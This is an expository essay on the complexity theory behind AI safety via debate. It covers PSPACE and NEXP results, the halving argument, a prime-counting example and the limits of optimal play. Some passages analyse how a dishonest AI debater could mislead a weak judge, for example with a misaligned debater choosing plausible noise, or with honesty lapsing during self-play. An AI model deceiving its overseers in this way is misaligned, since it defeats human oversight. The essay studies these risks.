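# What complexity-theoretic results on AI safety via debate assume about optimal play

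## Background on complexity classes and perfectly played games

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, and training rewards the one that wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines the game as follows. Both debaters, called Alice and Bob in the literature, see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so each has reason only to maximise its own chance of winning.

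The debate proposal by Irving and colleagues includes a theorem that debates can decide every problem in a large class called PSPACE if the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm and both debaters play optimally. Later work claims that debates with cross-examination can decide every problem in the still larger class NEXP. The terms used in these results come from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, and from the theory of finite games, which defines perfect play.

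### Problems and the resources they need

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no problem is a family of questions. For example, "Is 91 prime?" is one instance of the problem "Is this number prime?". Each instance is written as a string of bits. Complexity theorists identify the problem with the set of strings for which the correct answer is yes, and they call this set a language. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention for debate, so a string $x$ belongs to the language $L$ exactly when the correct answer on $x$ is yes.

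An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length $n$, it takes at most about $n^k$ steps for some fixed $k$. For $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps finishes in a million steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves, such as whether a given number is prime.

NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. One example is deciding whether a social network contains $k$ people who are all friends with each other. A list of the $k$ names proves a yes and is easy to check. But Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that nobody knows a way to find 300 mutual friends on Facebook that is significantly faster than trying every group of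 that size.

The definition of NP requires short, checkable proofs for yes answers but not for no answers, and this matters for debate. Barrington and Maciel (2000), in *Lecture 11*, use the example of colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. A valid colouring proves that one exists. If none exists, nobody knows of a short message that would always prove this to a polynomial-time checker, even when the sender is certain of it.

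PSPACE contains the problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the length of the question, with no limit on time. Polynomial memory allows much longer computations than polynomial time does, because an algorithm can erase and reuse memory. For instance, a program can count the primes of up to $n$ bits by stepping through all $2^n$ candidates, storing only the current candidate, a running total and some scratch work. A standard PSPACE problem is deciding who wins from a given Go position on an $n \times n$ board, with a polynomial cap on the number of moves.

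NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP. Its yes-answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and that a checker can verify in exponential time. One problem in NEXP is deciding whether a network of $2^n$ points has a three-colouring, given a program that computes whether any two points are linked. The program is short, but a colouring that proves the answer is yes has $2^n$ entries, too many for a polynomial-time judge to read.

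### Which of these classes differ

Each class contains the one before it. A program with polynomial memory can try every possible short proof in turn, erasing as it goes, so PSPACE contains NP. A machine with $s$ bits of memory has only about $2^s$ states, so it either halts within exponential time or loops forever. EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, therefore contains PSPACE, and NEXP contains EXP.

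Proving that a larger class really is larger is much harder, and it has been done only for some pairs of classes. P differs from EXP, and therefore from NEXP. The argument goes back to Hartmanis and Stearns. *Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), a survey of Larry Stockmeyer's work, summarises their method as simulating machines with the smaller time bound and doing the opposite. The argument uses a program that reads the text of another program, runs that program with its own text as input for exponentially many steps, and gives the opposite answer. No polynomial-time program can agree with it on every input, because the two disagree when the input is the polynomial-time program's own text (padded, if necessary, so that the simulation has time to finish). A refinement of the same idea shows that NP differs from NEXP.

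Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE. A proof would have to show that some problem solvable in linear memory cannot be solved in time $n^k$ for any $k$. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) shows that some problems solvable in linear memory need almost $n^2$ steps on a standard machine model, whereas earlier bounds for general models had reached only about $n \log n$. The result follows from a new simulation that runs any $t$-step computation on that model in about $\sqrt{t \log t}$ memory. Reducing the memory to $t^{\varepsilon}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$ would prove P ≠ PSPACE. Since P differs from EXP, at least one of P ≠ PSPACE and PSPACE ≠ EXP must be true, but nobody has proved either.

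If P equalled PSPACE, the first debate theorem would still be true, but it would add nothing to what a polynomial-time judge can settle, because the judge could in principle settle every PSPACE question alone. This possibility does not arise for the NEXP claim, because P and NEXP have been proved to be different.

Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, and therefore that P ≠ PSPACE. Neither is proved, and *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts how OpenAI disproved another conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, in October 2026. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the standard NP problem about satisfying a logical formula, needs time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$. The new algorithm beats that bound but is still far slower than polynomial time. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his credence in P ≠ NP from 97%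 to 95% after the refutation, then raising it to 96% when AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture in November. Aaronson thinks a proof of P ≠ NP might come at any time, while Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime.

Even a proof that settled whether P equals NP would not settle what can be computed in practice. Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that software could work well on the instances people care about even if P ≠ NP. The classes describe how the resources needed to solve the hardest instances grow with the size of the question.

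### Game trees and optimal play

The games in the debate theorems are finite and have perfect information. Play ends after a bounded number of moves, chance plays no part, and each player sees every earlier move. Such a game can be drawn as a tree in which the root is the opening position, the branches are legal moves, and the leaves are the positions where play stops.

Every leaf is marked 1 if Alice wins there and 0 if Bob does. Backward induction then marks the other positions, working up from the leaves. A position where Alice moves is marked 1 if at least one branch leads to a 1. A position where Bob moves is marked 1 only if every branch leads to a 1, because Bob will take a 0 if there is one. Every position gets exactly one mark, and the mark at the root is the game value. If it is 1, Alice has a winning strategy, which is a rule for choosing moves that wins against every possible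 opponent. She wins by always moving to a position marked 1. If the game value is 0, Bob has a winning strategy. In optimal play, or minimax play, each side secures the best result it can guarantee against the strongest opponent. The game value is the result when both sides play this way.

The game tree determines the game's value, whether or not anyone can work it out. Suppose two players alternate for 100 moves and each move is a single bit. The tree has $2^{100}$ leaves. Alice makes 50 of the moves, and a table of her replies to everything Bob might have done has $2^{50} - 1$ entries, or about $10^{15}$. Some games have a winning rule that fits in a sentence, such as "copy the opponent's last move", but there is no guarantee that a given game has one.

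Backward induction needs little memory. Barrington and Maciel describe it as a recursive search that goes down one branch, reports the winner, backs up and tries the next. The search stores only the line of play it is currently exploring. For the 100-move game, that takes 100 bits and some bookkeeping, although the running time is still astronomical.

### From games to formulas

"Alice can win" means that there exists a move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there exists a further move for Alice, and so on, such that the final position is a win for her. Logicians write $\exists$ for "there exists" and $\forall$ for "for every", and call these symbols quantifiers.

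The smallest example has two moves of one bit each:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; (x \neq y)$$

In words, there is a bit $x$ such that for every bit $y$, $x$ differs from $y$. As a game, Alice picks $x$, Bob sees it and picks $y$, and Alice wins if the bits differ. If she plays 0, Bob plays 0. If she plays 1, Bob plays 1. Both of her moves lead to positions marked 0, so the game value is 0 and the statement is false. Bob's winning strategy is to copy. Reverse the order and the result reverses too:

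$$\forall y\, \exists x\; (x \neq y)$$

Bob now has to choose his bit first, and Alice answers with the other bit, so the statement is true. The two games have the same winning condition and differ only in the order of moves.

With a third move, Alice's strategy must specify her last move for each reply Bob could make. Suppose Alice chooses a bit $x$, Bob chooses a bit $y$, and Alice then chooses a bit $z$. She wins if at least one of $x$ and $y$ is 1 and $z$ also differs from $y$. If she opens with $x = 0$, Bob plays $y = 0$ and she loses whatever $z$ she chooses. If she opens with $x = 1$, the first condition holds, and she can meet the second by choosing $z$ to be the opposite of $y$. The game value is therefore 1, and her winning strategy is "play 1, then play the opposite of Bob's bit". No fixed pair of bits is a winning strategy, because her last move must depend on Bob's.

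Another natural question of this form, from Barrington and Maciel, is whether a given logic circuit is the smallest one that computes its function. Bob names a smaller circuit that he says computes the same function, and Alice replies with an input on which the two circuits disagree. Such an input always exists if the original circuit is the smallest; otherwise, Bob can win by naming a smaller equivalent circuit. The referee only needs to compare the circuits' sizes and run each once on Alice's input.

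A quantified Boolean formula is a string of quantifiers over bits, followed by an ordinary logical formula in those bits. Alice chooses the values of the $\exists$ variables and Bob those of the $\forall$ variables, in the order in which they appear, and Alice wins if the resulting formula is true. Deciding which quantified Boolean formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE reduces to it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore imply that P equals PSPACE.

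### The alternation theorem of 1981

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) established the general link between games and memory in *Alternation*. They studied the alternating machine, an imaginary computer that can have several possible next steps. A configuration (a complete snapshot of the machine) in an existential state leads to acceptance if at least one successor does, while one in a universal state requires every successor to lead to acceptance. These are the marking rules of backward induction, with existential states for Alice's turns and universal states for Bob's. They proved that alternating machines running in polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which is the result that matters for debate. In terms of games, PSPACE is the class of problems expressible as perfect-information games of polynomial length whose outcome a polynomial-time algorithm can check.

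The recursive search gives one direction of the proof. It stores only one line of play at a time, so polynomial memory is enough to find the winner of a game of polynomial length.

The other direction requires turning an arbitrary computation with polynomial memory into a short game, even though the computation may run for exponentially many steps. The game does this by repeatedly halving the computation. In Barrington and Maciel's version, Alice claims that the machine gets from configuration $u$ to configuration $v$ within $\ell$ steps, and she must name the configuration $w$ at the midpoint. Bob then challenges one half, either $u$ to $w$ or $w$ to $v$, and that half becomes the new claim. After 1,000 rounds, a computation of $2^{1000}$ steps shrinks to a single step, which the referee can check directly. If Alice's original claim is true, she names the true midpoint each time and every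 later claim is also true. If it is false, at least one half is false whatever midpoint she names, and Bob challenges that half.

The limit on length matters because, as Chandra and colleagues also showed, alternating machines with polynomial memory but no polynomial time limit solve exactly the problems in EXP. Fortnow records that generalised Hex is PSPACE-complete, whereas checkers on an $N \times N$ board, whose rules put no polynomial cap on the number of turns, is EXP-complete. Finding the winner at generalised checkers therefore provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, while the same claim about Hex is still a conjecture.

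In the same survey, thirteen years before the debate proposal, Fortnow explains the 1981 result with two players who take turns writing down bits and "a fixed polynomial-time computable judge" that then determines the winner. Li and colleagues likewise trace the idea of computationally unbounded parties convincing a polynomial-time verifier to the alternation paper. The older work did not need to explain how anyone would find the moves, because an alternating machine accepts when the marking gives its starting configuration a 1, and this definition involves no player who has to compute anything. To play the halving game well, however, Alice must know the state of a machine halfway through as many as $2^{1000}$ steps, and Bob must know which half of a false claim is false.

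## The 2018 proof that debate decides every problem in PSPACE

Irving and colleagues apply the 1981 result on alternation to AI systems. They prove that for any problem $L$ in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play solves $L$ in a debate with polynomially many statements. The judge is an algorithm $H$ that reads a question $q$ and the debaters' statements and returns one bit. Alice wins if the bit is 1, and Bob wins if it is 0. Optimal play solves $L$ if Alice has a winning strategy on exactly those questions whose correct answer is yes.

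This game is simpler than the one in the proposal, where each debater picks an answer and both may pick the same one. In the theorem, Alice always argues for yes and Bob always argues for no, so one of them always defends a false answer. The theorem guarantees that a suitable judge exists for each problem in PSPACE, but the judge may differ from problem to problem. It does not guarantee that any particular judge, such as a given person, is suitable.

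### From no statements to polynomially many

The number of statements determines which problems a debate can decide:

| Statements | Alice can win if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P |
| 1 | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
| 2 | $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\mathsf{P}$ |
| $n$ (fixed) | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots,x_{n-1})$ | $\Sigma_n\mathsf{P}$ |
| polynomial in the length of $q$ | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

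With no statements, the judge answers alone. Irving and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers its supervisor can already give. With one statement, Alice proposes a solution and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning with a single agent, which can find solutions the judge can recognise but could not have found.

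With a second statement, Bob can reply. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and the judge can compare any two destinations but cannot survey them all. Alice names Alaska. If a better place exists, Bob names it and wins, so Alice can win only by naming the best destination. The judge makes one comparison, however many destinations there are. Problems of the form "there is an $x$ that no $y$ defeats" make up the class $\Sigma_2\mathsf{P}$.

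Each further statement adds a quantifier and moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, which is the union of $\Sigma_n\mathsf{P}$ over all fixed $n$. Because $n$ is fixed, a million-bit question gets no more statements than a hundred-bit one. If the number of statements can instead grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE.

These correspondences are much older than the debate proposal. Drucker's *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates* dates both to 1976, crediting the one for a fixed number of rounds essentially to Stockmeyer and to Wrathall, and the one for polynomially many rounds to Chandra and Stockmeyer. Complexity theorists already called such games debate systems, and the 2018 paper proposed training AI systems on them.

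### Writing a long computation as a short debate

The published proof is two sentences long because it cites a textbook theorem. Under this theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time procedure that turns each question into a quantified Boolean formula that is true exactly when the answer is yes. The debaters then debate the question by playing the game on that formula.

Most of the work lies in the cited theorem. Take a machine that decides $L$ with polynomial memory, and write $\psi_i(A,B)$ for the statement that it gets from configuration $A$ to configuration $B$ in at most $2^i$ steps. The halving game suggests this definition, where $\wedge$ means "and":

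$$\psi_i(A,B) = \exists C\; \big(\psi_{i-1}(A,C) \wedge \psi_{i-1}(C,B)\big)$$

The definition is correct but far too long. Each level contains two copies of the level below, so a computation of $2^{1000}$ steps needs a formula with $2^{1000}$ parts. Rao (2018), in *Lecture 12*, points out that the definition has not yet used the quantifier $\forall$. With it, one copy is enough:

$$\psi_i(A,B) = \exists C\, \forall X\, \forall Y\; \Big(\big[(X{=}A \wedge Y{=}C) \vee (X{=}C \wedge Y{=}B)\big] \Rightarrow \psi_{i-1}(X,Y)\Big)$$

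Here $\vee$ means "or" and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". In the debate, Alice names the midpoint $C$ and Bob names a pair of configurations $X$ and $Y$. If Bob's pair is one of the two halves, the debate continues on that half. If he names any other pair, the condition in square brackets is false, so the implication is true and Alice wins. The quantifier $\forall$ therefore represents Bob's challenge in the halving game.

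Each level now adds only about as many symbols as a configuration has bits. In *Lecture Notes 7*, Bun (2023) bounds the whole formula by a constant times $m^2$, where $m$ is the number of bits in a configuration. If $m$ is 1,000, the machine has at most $2^{1000}$ configurations, so 1,000 halvings are enough, and Alice's midpoints total a million bits. The judge can therefore read the whole debate, even if the computation lasts longer than any physical process could.

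The judge $H$ writes out the formula for $q$, fills in the values from the transcript and evaluates the result, all in polynomial time. Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true, and the formula is true exactly when the machine answers yes. This proves the theorem.

### Why debate stops at PSPACE

Irving and colleagues head their discussion "DEBATE = PSPACE", but the theorem covers only half of the equation, that debate decides every problem in PSPACE. The other half is that no debate of this kind decides a problem outside PSPACE. Drucker states both halves as an "if and only if", and the proof adds up the memory needed to find the game value by recursive search.

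Suppose a debate has $k$ statements of $m$ bits each, and let $S(j)$ be the memory the search needs when $j$ statements remain. The search reuses the same memory for every candidate statement, so each level adds only the current candidate and the best result so far, which gives

$$S(j) = S(j-1) + O(m).$$

Rao uses the same recurrence for quantified formulas. At the bottom level, $S(0)$ is the judge's memory, which is polynomial because an algorithm cannot write to more memory cells than it takes steps. Adding up the levels gives $S(k) = S(0) + O(km)$, which is also polynomial. For 100 statements of 1,000 bits each, the tree has $2^{100{,}000}$ leaves, but the search needs little more than 100,000 bits on top of the judge's memory.

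Debate with a polynomial-time judge cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, even if the debaters have unlimited computing power. A protocol for deciding such problems therefore has to change the rules of the game. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) still starts from the result that debate with unbounded debaters and a polynomial-time judge decides exactly the problems in PSPACE.

### Counting primes with a perfect opponent

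Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the problem of counting primes, and a small case shows every move. There are six primes up to 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice claims that there are seven. She must now divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob chooses which half she has to defend. The true counts are in brackets:

| Round | Alice's counts | Bob challenges |
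|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8: 4 (4); 9–16: 3 (2) | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–12: 1 (1); 13–16: 2 (1) | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–14: 1 (1); 15–16: 1 (0) | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15: 1 (0); 16: 0 (0) | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5 and names Bob the winner. Before that, the judge only had to check four sums: 4 + 3 = 7, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 0 = 1.

Alice could have moved the extra prime to a different range, but she could not have removed it. If she had given the true counts for both halves in the first round, they would have added up to 6, and the judge would have seen that this did not match her total. If she had said 5 and 2, Bob would have challenged the lower half. Whenever her total for a range is wrong and her counts for its two parts add up to that total, at least one of those counts is also wrong. Bob can therefore challenge a wrong count in every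 round until only a single number is left, where the judge can see the error. If Alice opens with the true count of 6 and stays truthful, Bob has no winning reply.

For the primes of up to 100 bits, the same debate takes 100 rounds. The judge performs 100 additions and one primality test, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The debaters have to count the primes, and the fastest algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for primes of up to $n$ bits, or about $10^{15}$ steps here. Bob also needs to know the true count in one of the halves in every round, because if he guesses, he will usually end up pursuing a true claim.

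Halving also works for averages over large data sets. Alice states the mean, then the mean of each half, and so on down to a single data point. A million data points take about 20 rounds. Irving and colleagues note two drawbacks of this protocol: the judge must understand the description of every subset, and the debaters must be able to compute statistics over it.

### How one path can settle the question

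In the prime debate, the judge sees four of Bob's choices and never learns what would have happened after the others. A picture from Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, explains why this is enough. It shows a strategy as a subtree of the full debate tree that keeps one branch wherever the strategy's owner moves and every branch wherever the opponent moves.

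A debate of 100 one-bit statements, made alternately by Alice and Bob, has a tree of $2^{100}$ paths. A strategy for either debater keeps a subtree with $2^{50}$ of them. Alice's subtree and Bob's share exactly one path, the debate that takes place. If Alice follows a winning strategy, she wins on all $2^{50}$ paths in her subtree, including the shared one, whatever Bob does. The judge can learn the value of the whole tree from one leaf because a debater following a winning strategy rules out every path on which the verdict would be wrong.

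The inference depends on how the debaters chose the path. If Bob has a winning strategy but plays something else, Alice may win, and the transcript may look no different from one of a debate she would have won against optimal play. Irving and colleagues therefore describe a path chosen by strong debaters as evidence about the tree. They compare it to Go, where an amateur who watches two professionals play one game learns something about which is the better player, even without being able to assess the moves.

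The debaters also have to stick to one line of argument. In the holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob counters with Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", she should have lost, because Bali was a sufficient objection to her original answer. This rule keeps debates short, since arguments usually become long by covering many branches, though it would be strange in a discussion between people who hope to learn from each other.

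Condon and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the judge tosses a number of coins logarithmic in the length of the question and reads only a constant number of bits of the transcript. The judge is always right when the answer is yes and Alice plays correctly. When the answer is no and Bob plays correctly, the judge errs with probability at most one half, and repeated checks reduce this. The result requires debaters to encode their statements so that any falsehood leaves traces throughout the transcript. Condon and colleagues compare the judge to a voter too busy to hear more than a few sound bites of a debate between two candidates.

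### Simulations with and without chance

The halving game also applies to simulations, such as a model of a physical system, if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute each step. Alice states the final result, and repeated halving narrows the dispute to a single step. For a simulation with a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds.

This works because a deterministic system has only one correct next state at every step. If Alice states a wrong final result, some step leading to that result must be wrong, and Bob can lead the judge to it.

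Chance removes that guarantee. Suppose a marker starts at 0 and a fair coin moves it one place up or down at each of 1,024 steps. Asked where it typically ends up, Alice claims that it ended at 1,024. Asked for the midpoint, she says 512. After ten rounds of halving, the debate reaches a single step, say from 700 to 701. A fair coin produces that move half the time, so the judge has no reason to reject it. The whole run has a probability of $2^{-1024}$, but it contains no impossible step for Bob to expose. More generally, Irving and colleagues note that a misaligned Alice could choose the noise so that each step is plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely.

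The failure is consistent with the theorem. The question can include the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, which makes the simulation deterministic. But the debaters would then have to reproduce the exact outcome for that seed. Irving and colleagues think practical systems probably could not learn to do this, especially if the simulated environment is chaotic.

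They consider two other remedies. Bob could point to a quantity that evolves implausibly, such as the average move in the coin example, which should be close to zero, but they doubt that such a quantity always exists. Bob could also present a second plausible run that leads to a very different conclusion. That would help against a misleading run, but a dishonest debater could use the same tactic to cast doubt on a fair one. The 2018 paper leaves the problem open. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols for computations with random steps.

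### The central claim and the hopes for training

The case for using debate on real AI systems depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. The theorem does not prove this claim. Irving and colleagues call it their central claim and say that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

The theorem cannot support the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because nothing is hard for an unbounded debater. The proof shows that every false answer has a refutation, but not how much computation it takes to find one. The theorem holds in the prime debate even though lying there takes less computation than refuting the lie. Alice can invent counts that add up without knowing anything about primes, but Bob has to know the true counts to choose the right half.

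A human judge who already believes a false answer may not accept the premises of Bob's refutation, even if both debaters do. Irving and colleagues discuss this worry as belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) similarly argues that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

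If the central claim is true, Irving and colleagues also hope that both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. They hope, too, that gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can find approximate equilibria through self-play, that training remains stable around them, and that the resulting debaters are about as capable as AI systems trained without any safety measures. They refer to Nash equilibria rather than optimal play partly because some versions of debate have simultaneous moves, and partly because debaters with limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of imperfect information.

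None of these hopes follows from the theorem. Irving and colleagues know of no theory that explains why self-play should converge stably to optimal play, and they describe how it might not. Two debaters could learn to be honest and to point out flaws, then forget how to expose lies because there are none left to expose. One debater could then start lying again and win for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but is not guaranteed to.

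Real debaters will only approximate optimal play. The hope is that debaters close to the optimum may sometimes miss arguments but will not mislead the judge on purpose. Irving and colleagues call this "far from a solid argument", and in OpenAI's announcement of the proposal they say that there is no guarantee of optimal play or of correct statements.

### The first experiments

The only machine-learning experiment in the 2018 paper uses MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network, the judge, to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image, and one had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They named their digits and then took turns revealing one pixel each, and the judge decided which digit fitted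 the six pixels better. Its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance. Without this requirement, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the judge's accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

Irving and colleagues did not train the debaters. They chose each move with a tree search of 10,000 trial continuations, which could use the judge itself to evaluate the outcome of each. The experiment therefore approximates optimal play in a six-move game, but provides little evidence about whether training would find such play in a longer one. The judge was also fallible, and even with both sides playing close to their best, the liar won on 11.1% of the images, most often by passing off some other digit as an 8 or a 9. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored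 in AI Debate?* (2019) reports that Kovařík followed up the experiment in the same year by using debate to train an image classifier.

Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game among people at OpenAI. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued over which it was, and each could reveal one pixel to a judge who could not see the picture. The honest debater usually won. The players generally limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because detailed lies are hard to construct. This is some evidence for the central claim, but both debaters could see the answer at a glance.

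### The paper's own disclaimers

Irving and colleagues describe the complexity-class results as "analogies only" and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude that, at least in theory, the limits on debate could come from the models' capacity and how well they can be trained rather than from the judge's weakness.

They also suggest, based on the PSPACE argument, that there is a threshold of judge performance above which only the debaters' capacity matters in practice, and they ask whether people are above it. The proof contains no such threshold because its judge never makes an error, so it does not show how many errors a debate could tolerate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), which analyses debate as a way of training models, finds that a few wrong judgements can lead to a large error in what the models learn. It notes that earlier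 work mostly analysed the game between the debaters for a known judge and ignored the training.

Irving and colleagues put richer theoretical models first on their list of future work. They write that their own model, which has a limited but error-free judge and debaters with unlimited computing power, leaves out many important considerations.

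## What optimal play means in the theorem and what truth it delivers

The 2018 theorem is stated for optimal play by both debaters, but its proof requires only one of them to play optimally. On any question, exactly one debater has a winning strategy, and the verdict is correct if that debater follows it, however the opponent plays. A winning strategy is therefore dominant, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues regard this guarantee as much stronger than a promise that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, because that reply may depend on the opponent's strategy in complicated ways.

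Nobody knows beforehand which debater has the winning strategy, because knowing that would mean knowing the answer. Debate gives the right verdict on every question only if Alice and Bob each win whenever they can.

### What the winning moves cost

If a procedure $M$ picks a winning move in every position that has one, it can play both sides of a debate, and the judge will always reach the correct verdict from the transcript. When the correct answer is yes, Alice starts in a won position, and $M$ keeps her in won positions until the judge names her the winner. When the answer is no, $M$ does the same for Bob. This takes one call to $M$ per move and one run of the judge, so if $M$ ran in polynomial time, a polynomial-time algorithm could answer the question without any debaters. For the game on quantified Boolean formulas, that would mean P = PSPACE.

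Finding winning moves is therefore, in general, as hard as any problem in PSPACE. It is also no harder, because the recursive search through the game tree finds them with polynomial memory. The theorem would still hold for debaters limited to polynomial memory, as long as they had exponential time. Although the judge does little work, the debaters and the judge together do at least as much as it would take to answer the question directly.

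*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls the assumption of unbounded debaters "of course unrealistic". *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* gives a reason to agree, the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a (quantum) Turing machine can efficiently simulate every physically possible computer. If the thesis is true, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones. When a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. On this view, AI debaters will outdo their judges mainly by having learned more about typical cases, whereas the theorem concerns computing power on the worst cases.

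### A Bob who guesses

In the prime debate, a debater who has a winning strategy can lose because he cannot find it. Alice again claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She knows the true counts and lies only about the number 15. Bob cannot count primes, so he picks a half at random in each of the four rounds. He reaches 15 only if he guesses right all four times, a 1/16 chance. After any wrong guess, Alice is defending a true count and wins by telling the truth from then on.

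Over a 64-bit range, Bob's chance of catching the one false entry is $2^{-64}$. At a billion debates a second, he would expose the lie about once every 585 years. Even if he can exactly count any range of up to $2^{40}$ numbers, about a trillion, he plays only the last 41 rounds perfectly and has to guess in the first 23. He then wins roughly one debate in eight million.

The judge makes no mistake in any of these debates. Every sum Alice gives is correct, and when Bob guesses wrong, she is right about whether the last number is prime or composite.

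A debater who usually finds the winning move can still lose. Suppose the debater with the winning strategy makes 100 moves, slips on each with an independent probability of 1%, and faces an opponent who will win after any slip. The verdict is right only if the debater never slips, which has probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. For the verdict to be right 99% of the time, the slip rate would have to be about one move in 10,000.

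This calculation illustrates the worst case. In many games, a player has several winning moves, and an opponent may miss a mistake or later lose the advantage it gave them. But the prime debate is close to the worst case for Bob, because if Alice knows the true counts, she leaves him only one winning choice per round.

### Why a true near-equilibrium is enough

Distance from optimal play can also mean how much a player loses by playing imperfectly. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) gives the standard definition. A pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain more than ε by switching to any other strategy. In a debate, the gain is an increase in the probability of winning.

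By this measure, the theorem tolerates imperfect play well. Let $u(\sigma,\tau)$ be the probability that Alice wins when she plays $\sigma$ and Bob plays $\tau$, and suppose that this pair is an ε-Nash equilibrium. If the correct answer is yes, Alice has a winning strategy $\sigma^*$, so $u(\sigma^*,\tau) = 1$. Switching to it would gain her $1 - u(\sigma,\tau)$. Since she cannot gain more than ε,

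$$u(\sigma,\tau) \;\geq\; 1 - \varepsilon.$$

If the correct answer is no, the same argument applies to Bob. Either way, the verdict is right with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, however long the debate is.

The slip calculation is consistent with this. The debater who slips on 1% of moves wins with probability 0.37 but could win with certainty by playing the winning strategy. Because switching would gain the debater 0.63, that pair of strategies is far from an equilibrium, even though 99% of the moves are right.

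Training measures average results over many questions, and a similar bound holds for averages. Suppose neither debater can raise its average win rate by more than $\varepsilon$. Then wrong verdicts on yes-questions make up at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all debates, because Alice could turn each of them into a win. The same holds for Bob on no-questions, so at most a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of all verdicts are wrong. But the errors may all fall on one rare kind of question, and every verdict on that kind may be wrong.

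One of the worries Irving and colleagues list is their uncertainty about play that is close to equilibrium but not at it, including whether debaters would stay honest. They thought honesty would depend on the judge's instructions, particularly on how much the judge values a better argument compared with having a flaw pointed out. They expected that someone could adapt their model to define and analyse approximately optimal play, and the short argument above does this for verdicts in the theorem's game. They treated whether practical training can find such play as a separate question.

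### Deviations that training cannot find

The proof depends on the phrase "any other strategy" because it considers a debater switching to the winning strategy. Training compares the current strategy only with alternatives that the network can represent and the optimiser can reach. If the winning strategy is not among them, training can settle where neither debater finds an improvement, even though one of them could go from always losing to always winning by switching to it. The debaters are then in equilibrium in a game restricted to the strategies training can find, and the value of that game can differ from that of the full game.

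*Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) makes the difference precise with a game that uses a sealed envelope. Alice chooses one of two options and seals her choice in the envelope. Bob names an option, and Alice then opens the envelope or destroys it. She wins only if she opens it and the two choices differ. Computers can play this game with a commitment scheme, a cryptographic method in which Alice sends her choice in encrypted form and cannot later reveal a different one.

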